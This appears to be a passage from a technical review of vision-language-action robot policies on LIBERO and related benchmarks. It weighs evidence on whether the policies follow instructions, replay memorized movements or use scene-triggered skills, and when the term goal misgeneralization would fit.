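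The information argument implies that only extra tasks in the same layout make the instruction necessary, though extra phrasings may help a policy tolerate new wording. The imbalance argument suggests adding phrasings if the problem is too little variety in the language. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) cites an audit which found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA training data are linguistically unique. But if a layout has one task and researchers write 100 equally common phrasings of it, H(l|v) rises from 0 to 6.6 bits while I(l;a|v) stays at zero, because every phrasing calls for the same movement.

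To test their explanation, Xu and colleagues first trained the action network on images and actions with the language hidden, and only then added the instructions. Their simulated pick-and-place benchmark draws four objects at random for each scene and picks the target at random, so the scene doesn't reveal the task. The table shows success rates in percent. In the rows marked "blocked", the researchers stopped the action network's updates from reaching the vision-language model.

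| Training | Seen objects | Unseen objects | Unseen containers | Unseen objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| One stage, updates blocked | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Two stages | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |
| Two stages, updates blocked | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |

The first row supports the information argument. Ordinary training reached 88% on familiar objects because the policy had to use the words to pick the target in this benchmark. The second row weakens the idea that misleading updates cause the damage, since blocking them barely changed success on unseen objects and lowered it on unseen containers.

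The gain from two-stage training is large, but the inequality doesn't explain it. After the first stage, the network has learned exactly the vision-only solution that Xu and colleagues want to avoid. It can still gain at most ε by using the text, the same small amount as in ordinary training. A more likely explanation is that an action network that can already move the arm has less to learn once instructions are added, and so generalizes better to new ones.

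*LA4VLA* (2026) describes the reverse order, pretraining on instructions and actions without images. This also raised success on LIBERO, from 92.85% to 95.30%, slightly more than pretraining with images and text together (94.40%). These are ordinary success rates on a benchmark where most scenes identify the task, so they are weak evidence about instruction following. The gains from both orders do suggest that pretraining the action network helps whichever input comes first.

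### A colour code that the policy did not learn

If the information argument is right and a policy ignores the instruction wherever the image identifies the task, adding a visual clue to LIBERO-Goal should make it ignore the instruction there too. Xie and Alanwar could test this prediction.

They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model on LIBERO-Goal twice, using the OpenVLA-OFT recipe for 15,005 steps. In one run, they painted a coloured square near the top left corner of every image from the fixed camera, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The square was 32 pixels wide and the image 256. The control run had no squares. With the squares, the image determined the task in every training frame, so H(l|v) was zero, as in LIBERO-Object.

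The policy nevertheless followed the words. When the square showed the colour for the scene's own task but the instruction named another task, the policy completed the instructed task in 92% of episodes, against 93% for the control. When the text was unreadable, it completed the task matching the colour in only 7 to 8% of episodes, against 3 to 6% for the control. Removing the square, or changing it to match the instruction, changed no result by more than 5 percentage points, which is about the margin of error for 450 episodes.

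A scene that identifies the task allows a policy to ignore the instruction but doesn't force it to. When either input is sufficient, the policy can learn to use one or a mixture of both. Xie and Alanwar explain which input it uses by competition during training. In their account, the first input to lower the loss leaves little error for the other to correct, so the network stops learning from the other. OpenVLA had learned to connect instructions with actions before this fine-tuning, so it could use the text to lower the loss before it learned to use the unfamiliar coloured square.

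In a toy model, a network predicts a number y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both inputs always equal y in the training data. Both weights start at zero, and each update changes a weight in proportion to the remaining error and to that input's learning speed. Once the weights sum to 1, the error is zero and further training doesn't change them. If the first input's learning speed is nine times the second's, the weights end at 0.9 and 0.1. The network then fits the training data perfectly, but when the inputs disagree, its prediction is nine tenths of the way from the second input to the first.

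Xie and Alanwar think the layout had the head start on LIBERO-Object because the vision encoder already represents objects and their positions. Competition could also explain why OpenVLA-OFT ignores the object's name there while their π0.5 checkpoint keeps some sensitivity to it, since the two models had different training before LIBERO. But nobody has measured the head start independently, so this account can be fitted to almost any result after the fact. It has to assume that the layout was ahead of the text and the text ahead of the coloured square.

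The experiment also lacks a control policy that sees the square but no instruction. If that policy had also failed to learn the colours, the problem would be the square itself, perhaps because the network passes on little detail from the corner of an image. Training was also fairly short, with only one run of each kind. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that their causal interpretation rests mainly on comparisons between suites and between the two models.

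*LangForce* provides further evidence that the training data alone don't determine whether a policy uses the instruction. Lian and colleagues added a term to the training objective that can distinguish between solutions the ordinary loss can't. The term favours internal action representations from which the network can predict the instruction better than from the images alone. On the same data, the method raised average success in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. The change in architecture alone accounted for 2.3 points of that gain.

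### Several tasks in one layout

Given the information argument, the most direct remedy is to record several tasks in the same layout. Hou and Zhao did this in *LangGap* by adding 59 new tasks to the Spatial, Object and Goal layouts of LIBERO. The released π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on LIBERO's 40 original tasks and in 21.4% on the new ones. It failed all 260 episodes in which the instruction named a new destination, but succeeded in 29.3% of those in which the instruction named a different object to move.

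They then recorded scripted demonstrations for some of the new tasks and fine-tuned π0.5 on five mixtures. The table shows the success rate (%) on the new tasks for each mixture.

| Tasks in the fine-tuning data | New tasks tested | Test episodes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 1 | 10 | 3.75 | 90.0 |
| 1 original and 5 new | 5 | 50 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| 40 original and 5 new | 5 | 50 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
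| 16 new | 16 | 80 | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| 40 original and 16 new | 16 | 80 | 26.2 | 27.5 |

The abstract describes the first result as a rise from 0 to 90%. This result shows that π0.5 can learn the movement, but with only one task in the data, the policy does not need the instruction. Hou and Zhao themselves attribute the 90% to memorization.

The rise from 0 to 28% is better evidence, though still weak. If the six tasks share a layout, as the design implies, a policy that ignored the text could average up to 20% on the five new tasks by always completing one of them. That would give 10 successes in 50 episodes, and the tested policy had 14. A policy averaging 20% would get 14 or more by chance about one time in nine.

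When Hou and Zhao added all 40 original tasks to the training mixture, success on the five new ones fell to 4%, which they call dilution. Both runs had 200,000 training steps of eight samples each, so each new task probably got about a seventh as much training in the larger mixture. The result doesn't show whether the policy relied less on the instruction or had too little training on the movements.

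The run with 16 new tasks suggests that the movements were the problem. The tasks come from three suites, so they have at least three layouts. A policy that ignored the text but always completed one of the trained tasks in each layout would have succeeded on at least 3 of the 16 tasks, or 19%. The fine-tuned policy succeeded 6.2% of the time on these tasks, which it had just been trained on, so it must often have failed to complete any of them, however it used the instruction.

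On LIBERO-Goal, several models learned to follow the instruction in more than 90% of episodes. This is a counterexample, at least for ten tasks in one layout, to Hou and Zhao's conclusion that VLA models have a fundamental difficulty with diverse instructions. Hou and Zhao's scripted demonstrations, small batches and limited form of fine-tuning may explain their poor results better than the number of tasks does.

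*CAST* (2025) adds counterfactual labels, which are other instructions the robot could have received in the recorded situations, to existing robot data. It compares two models that differ only in whether they were trained with these labels. The model trained without them largely ignored language in navigation tasks. In manipulation tasks with several plausible targets, such as a pot and a cloth, it often wavered between them, and the model trained with the labels succeeded twice as often.

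## Have these policies memorized trajectories, or learned goals that are not the instruction's?

When a trained policy can work without its instruction, instruction tests don't show what it learned instead. Suppose a robot reliably fetches the ketchup in one kitchen layout. It may have learned a stored movement, which it repeats whenever it recognizes the situation, even if the ketchup has moved. It may have learned a scene-triggered skill, where the layout determines the task but the cameras guide the arm to wherever the ketchup is now. Or it may pursue the instructed goal and fetch the ketchup because someone asked for it.

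Here, a policy's goal is an outcome it still brings about when its starting conditions change. This definition covers only behaviour, not what the network represents or wants. A robot that puts the ketchup in the basket when the ketchup starts in one spot has shown only that it can make that movement. If it also succeeds when the ketchup starts elsewhere on the table, and after someone bumps its arm, then having the ketchup in the basket is one of its goals.

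| Change to the test | Stored movement | Scene-triggered skill | Instructed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction names another object in view | Repeats the usual movement | Fetches the usual object | Fetches the named object |
| The usual object stands 10 cm away | Closes the gripper on the old spot | Follows the object | Follows the object |
| The usual object is missing | Closes the gripper on the empty spot | Has nothing to steer towards | Stops or searches |
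| Something pushes the arm off its path | Carries on and misses | Corrects the path | Corrects the path |

Swapped, blank and nonsense instructions all leave every object where it was in training, so a policy replaying a memorized trajectory moves the arm along the same path as one using a skill triggered by the scene. To tell the two apart, experimenters have to change what the cameras see or where the arm is.

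OpenVLA-OFT follows swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal, so the layout can't be triggering one fixed movement there. But a policy that had stored ten movements and used the instruction to choose among them would also pass that test.

### Removed, replaced and moved objects

Zhou and colleagues tested this on the task of putting the salad dressing in the basket. When they put a can of alphabet soup where the dressing bottle usually stood, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air at the usual spot. They show each result only on this task and report no success rates.

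Grasping the air is good evidence that the policy memorized a movement, because there was no object to steer towards. Grasping the soup is weaker evidence, because a skill like "take whatever is here" would produce the same grasp. Neither result fits a policy that pursues the instructed goal. However, the training data contain no scene with a missing target, so the policy never had a reason to check whether the target was there.

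Zhou and colleagues then moved the target by increasing distances. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 collapsed once the distance exceeded 0.2 units, while π0.5 kept some success up to roughly 0.4. If the units are the simulator's metres, these limits are 20 and 40 centimetres. They also write that even small offsets send the gripper to the old position. This is hard to reconcile with success rates that collapse only beyond 0.2 units, because a policy that literally replayed a trajectory should miss a bottle 10 centimetres away.

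The benchmark's position test swaps the target with another object. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of these episodes, while OpenVLA and π0 never did. Two later groups repeated the test with π0.5 and measured 34.2% and 33.2%, so its result is stable across laboratories.

### Distractors, displaced targets and dark cameras

Fei and colleagues split their layout changes into added objects and displaced targets. Added objects lowered success only marginally for π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, while displaced targets lowered it much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorized positions instead of recognizing the objects.

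Adding objects to the scene has little effect, which shows that these policies don't need the scene to match their training images exactly. Moving objects has a large effect. That could mean the policies are replaying memorized movements, but it could also mean they have learned a visual skill that generalizes poorly to positions not covered in training. Success rates can't separate the two explanations, because they count every miss the same, wherever the arm goes.

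Fei and colleagues also blacked out the cameras. With every camera black, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the third-person camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still scored 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3%.

The policies fail when all the camera images are black, so they aren't moving from the instruction alone. They could still be replaying stored movements, because the black images also remove the scene that would trigger them. The models can often finish a task with the wrist camera but without the overall view, which suggests that they use close-range images to guide the arm. A more direct test would black out the cameras a few steps after the start. A policy that replayed a movement would continue it to the end, while one that steered by sight would fail.

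*LA4VLA* describes a test that holds the instruction fixed and changes the image, using a small policy trained on short single movements, such as lowering an object. It reports that 98% of movements went in the instructed direction with the matching image, 63% with no image, and 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction. Chance is 50%, so the wrong image pulled the arm away from the instructed direction. This shows that images can override words, but the test covers single directions of motion, not whole tasks, so it doesn't show that the policy memorized a trajectory.

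### Where the gripper closes

To find out where the arm goes when it misses, Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, 2026) recorded where the gripper first closed. They counted a "reach" when it first closed on the requested object. They tested six policies, including TurboVLA, a small model less well known than the others.

The table gives the percentage of episodes with a reach. For the Object column, the target and another item swapped places, and each policy ran 500 episodes. For the Goal columns, Zhang, Li and colleagues moved the bowl, the cream cheese or the wine bottle and left its old place empty. These columns cover 40, 40 and 100 episodes, respectively.

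| Policy | Object, places swapped | Goal, moved under 20 cm | Goal, moved 20–30 cm | Goal, moved over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TurboVLA | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| π0-FAST | 0.0 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 3.0 |
| π0 | 0.0 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 24.0 |

In the Object test, every policy except π0.5 first closed its gripper at the target's position from the demonstrations in at least 93% of episodes. A policy that merely generalized poorly might instead miss in any direction. However, another item stood at that position and may have attracted the arm. The Goal test removes that possible cause, and OpenVLA-OFT still reached only 5% of the objects that had moved less than 20 centimetres.

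OpenVLA-OFT therefore comes closest to replaying a set of stored movements. On Goal, the instruction determines which movement it makes, and each movement ends at a nearly fixed place. π0 adjusts over short distances but not beyond 20 centimetres, much as Zhou and colleagues found. π0.5 reached every object within 20 centimetres and about a quarter of those beyond 30, which stored movements can't explain.

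### Places that the instruction selects

Zhang, Li and colleagues also kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Each LIBERO-Object task places its target at one of two fixed positions. They chose five scene-request pairs in which the requested object was not where it had been in its own demonstrations. The arm could therefore go to the scene's usual target, to the requested object, or to the position where the requested object had been in training. The table counts where the gripper first closed.

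| Policy | Episodes | At the scene's usual item | Where the named item stood in training | On the named item | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA ignored the new name. The three π models used it, but went to the place they associated with the name instead of to the object in the image. Zhang, Li and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut.

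It also complicates the earlier swap tests on this suite. With only two target positions, the newly named item and the scene's usual item will sometimes share a training position. An arm that goes there because of the new name then picks up the usual item, which is scored as ignoring the instruction. This may explain some of the failures that Fang and colleagues measured for π0 and π0.5 on Object. The earlier interpretation still holds for OpenVLA-OFT, which went to the usual item even when the two positions differed.

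If the target is always in the same place when a given instruction appears, the network can learn to associate the instruction with that place.

### A network that locates the object and still misses it

π0.5 has some ability to find a moved object that its ordinary behaviour conceals. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured attention from the words naming an object to the image patches that show it. After the object had moved, π0.5's attention there was 6.4 times the image average. In the four other policies they measured, it was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average.

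Attention alone doesn't show that the network uses the location, so they blocked one route at a time in 200 episodes with swapped positions. With neither route blocked, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 episodes. When the image positions could not attend to the instruction, it reached the object in none. When the action positions could not attend directly to the instruction, it reached the object in 64, and completed tasks rose from 15 to 81. The reach count can be lower than the number of completed tasks because it excludes two of the five tasks, in which the moved object stood at another task's usual position. In the original scenes, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded with the second block.

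The instruction thus has two opposing effects in π0.5. It helps the arm find the object through the image positions, but its direct effect on the action positions pulls the arm to the memorized place. In familiar scenes, both lead to the same spot. In π0, neither block produced a reach to the moved object under the same strict count.

They then used the two effects to correct the policy without retraining it. π0.5 starts from random noise and turns it into an action chunk over several small steps, and v is the network's predicted direction for each step. The correction is

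$$\tilde v=v+a\,v_g-b\,v_d,\qquad v_g=v-v_{\text{image}\nrightarrow\text{name}},\qquad v_d=v-v_{\text{action}\nrightarrow\text{text}}$$

The subscripts mark predictions made with one route blocked, either from the main camera's image positions to the object names or from the action positions to the instruction. So v_g is the contribution of locating the object, and v_d that of the direct route. With a = 5 and b = 1, reaches in the swapped Object scenes rose from 22.0% to 52.6% and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. With the milk, π0.5's reaches rose from 0 to 46 in 50 episodes. On standard LIBERO, success fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%.

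The correction didn't change the network's weights, so π0.5 must already have been able to carry out many of these movements at the new positions. This is evidence that the movements weren't purely memorized. The correction didn't help with the BBQ sauce, where the network's attention hardly distinguished the named item from others. Zhang, Li and colleagues chose a and b on some of the starting states they later used for evaluation, so the gains may be slightly too high.

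### Tracking the wrong object

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, tested choosing an object separately from tracking it. When they moved the target by 10 centimetres on LIBERO-Object, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 episodes. When they swapped the positions of two objects and kept the instruction the same, the policy went to the target's usual position in 25 of 30.

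The next test combined the changes by placing another item 10 centimetres from the target's usual place. In all nine episodes, π0.5 reached for that item at its shifted position instead of the named target. A memorized movement would have grasped at the target's usual place, which was empty, and a policy pursuing the instructed goal would have gone to the named target. π0.5 selected an object by its approximate location and then used vision to reach it, which fits a triggered skill, although nine episodes is a small sample.

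A larger set of 381 episodes covers all four suites, with changed positions, objects, destinations or verbs. Human annotators compared each episode with the original task, the requested one and the other demonstrated tasks:

| What π0.5 did | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Followed the scene's original task | 200 |
| Followed another demonstrated task | 59 |
| Combined parts of several tasks | 5 |
| Did what was asked, or nearly | 101 |
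| Collapsed without a coherent movement | 16 |

Chen, Hou and colleagues describe the 264 episodes in the first three rows as "retrieval-like". A second annotator labelled 117 of the episodes and agreed with the first on this distinction in about 91% of them. The label means that an episode resembled a familiar behaviour, so it can't show whether the network replayed a path or carried out a skill again. The shift tests provide evidence on that question, but they cover only one suite.

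π0.5 made different kinds of mistakes on different suites. On Goal, when several parts of the instruction changed at once, it did another demonstrated task in 21 of 30 episodes. On Spatial, when the instruction named a new destination, it put the bowl in the original place in all 30 episodes. GR00T N1.7 showed retrieval-like behavior in 73% of the same tests, compared with 69% for π0.5, but it did much worse when positions were swapped, with success rates of 1.2% on Spatial, 0.0% on Object, 2.2% on Goal and 0.2% on Long.

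On physical robots, the variety of positions in training has a large effect. Chen, Hou and colleagues trained policies for a UR5e arm on 400 demonstrations each. The policy trained on a single layout succeeded in all 40 trials at familiar positions but in only 3 of 40 at new ones. A policy trained on four layouts succeeded in 30 of 40 trials at new positions, and in 35 of 40 when each training update also paired demonstrations of the same instruction from different layouts. The single-layout policy had learned something tied to that layout, and more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't have fixed this. In the UR10e experiment of Grant and colleagues, by contrast, an ordinary π0.5 followed an object that had moved 10 to 15 centimetres.

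### Replay, disturbance and internal features

The simplest way to test whether replay can solve a LIBERO task is to play back the recorded commands from one demonstration, with no network or camera input, from each of the task's 50 fixed starting states and count the successes. The starting states vary so little that replay might do well on some tasks. If it did, a policy's ordinary success on those tasks would not show whether it uses its cameras. None of the studies discussed here ran this baseline.

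The nearest substitute for a blind replay test comes from *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026). They trained a network of about 90 million parameters that has an image encoder but no language encoder, and receives the task as an index into a list. The best versions scored 99.0% on LIBERO's Spatial suite, 100.0% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long. A policy can therefore score above 90% on LIBERO without understanding sentences or having large-scale robot pretraining. But this network receives camera images at every decision, so its success doesn't show that a blind replay would work.

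A disturbance during the episode would test more directly than a changed starting point whether a policy is replaying a memorized trajectory. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) describes LIBERO runs with noise in the actions and shifted objects and goal regions. It reports 70.9% success without recovery prompts and 82.6% when a rule that could read the simulator's state triggered them. The gain suggests new text can redirect the robot partway through a task. But the paper gives the same two figures for standard LIBERO and for its combined disturbance, so they can't show how well the policy recovers by itself.

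Changing the robot's starting pose is a mild version of the same test, because the objects stay put and only the path to them changes. In experiments by Fei and colleagues, this lowered the success rates of ten models by an average of 60 percentage points. π0 fell from 94.2% to 6.6% and OpenVLA-OFT from 97.1% to 37.2%. A policy with a robust visual skill should correct for the new starting pose, so these drops suggest that π0 in particular works only close to its demonstrated paths. However, an unfamiliar pose also changes the images and joint readings, and either change could disrupt the network.

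Sparse autoencoders could in principle identify a feature that encodes a stored movement. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closest to doing this. It extracts features from the activations at image positions and sorts them by whether they accompany successful episodes or a class of failures it calls state hallucination. But a feature that accompanies failure could equally reflect a confusing image or a memorized path. To identify a stored movement, researchers would have to activate the feature in a new scene and see the arm follow the old path.

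### The claim of "rote memorization"

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models with high LIBERO scores rely on "rote memorization of action sequences and environment layouts". Fei and colleagues make the narrower claim that models have learned where the targets are.

The 2026 results support much of the stronger claim for OpenVLA-OFT, and part of it for π0, which adjusts over short distances. π0.5 has largely memorized which place goes with which scene or instruction. The claim is wrong for π0.5 if it means that the policy memorized a fixed sequence of actions. Chen, Hou and colleagues describe its failures as "neither fixed-coordinate replay nor a complete loss of visual feedback", and the tracking tests support that description.

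Jiang, Tan and colleagues object that the changed scenes in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus lie outside the training range, so the drops in success might result from weak generalization. To test for overfitting within the range, they drew new starting states from LIBERO's own generator and ran 10,000 episodes per policy. Success changed by less than one point for all three policies, including π0.5, so they haven't memorized the 50 official starting states. However, the range is only a few centimetres wide, so a policy replaying a memorized movement might also pass this test if its grasp tolerated small position errors.

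On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, blocks can start anywhere within a range during training, but the official test fixes their positions. When Jiang, Tan and colleagues drew new positions from the training range, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 to 3.14 completed tasks out of five. Weak generalization to positions outside the training range therefore can't explain the drop.

A fault in LIBERO-PRO's released code also affects the argument. According to Chen, Hou and colleagues, the code takes the instruction from the task file's name, so in the paraphrase and changed-task conditions the policy receives the original sentence while the simulator scores the altered task. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the problem. With the correct instructions, π0.5 completed 53.0% of the changed tasks on Spatial, 11.0% on Object, 21.2% on Goal and 17.0% on Long, compared with the 0 to 2% that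 Zhou and colleagues had reported.

If the published runs used this code, as the gap suggests, many of the zeros came from robots that never received the new request, which explains them better than a failure to recombine skills. The published paraphrase scores also wouldn't measure how well the policies handle paraphrases, although π0.5 still scored between 90.8 and 99.0% when Chen, Hou and colleagues delivered the reworded sentences properly. The fault doesn't affect the tests with moved objects, because they keep the original instruction.

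### When "goal misgeneralization" would fit

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a system still acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. A system that breaks down in the new situation doesn't qualify.

To apply the term to a VLA policy, experimenters would have to name the unintended outcome in advance and instruct the robot to do something else. They would then have to show that the robot still brings about the unintended outcome when the starting conditions have changed enough that a memorized movement would miss. They would also have to show that the robot can carry out the instruction, because otherwise it might just lack the skill.

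OpenVLA-OFT doesn't meet this standard on LIBERO-Object. It does the usual task despite the instruction, but it can't do so competently once the target moves. The best candidate is π0.5 on the same suite, where the unintended goal would be to put whatever stands near the usual place in the basket. The nine episodes in which it followed the wrong item are some evidence for this, but they cover shifts of only 10 centimetres and record which item it picked up and tracked, not how often that item reached the basket.

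π0.5's default task on LIBERO-Goal, putting the bowl on the plate, is another candidate. Jang and colleagues observed it with the bowl in its usual place, where a stored movement would also have succeeded. The missing experiment is to leave the instruction blank and move the bowl by 10, 20 and 30 centimetres. If π0.5 still put the bowl on the plate, the default task would be a goal in the behavioural sense. If the gripper closed where the bowl used to be, it would be a stored movement.
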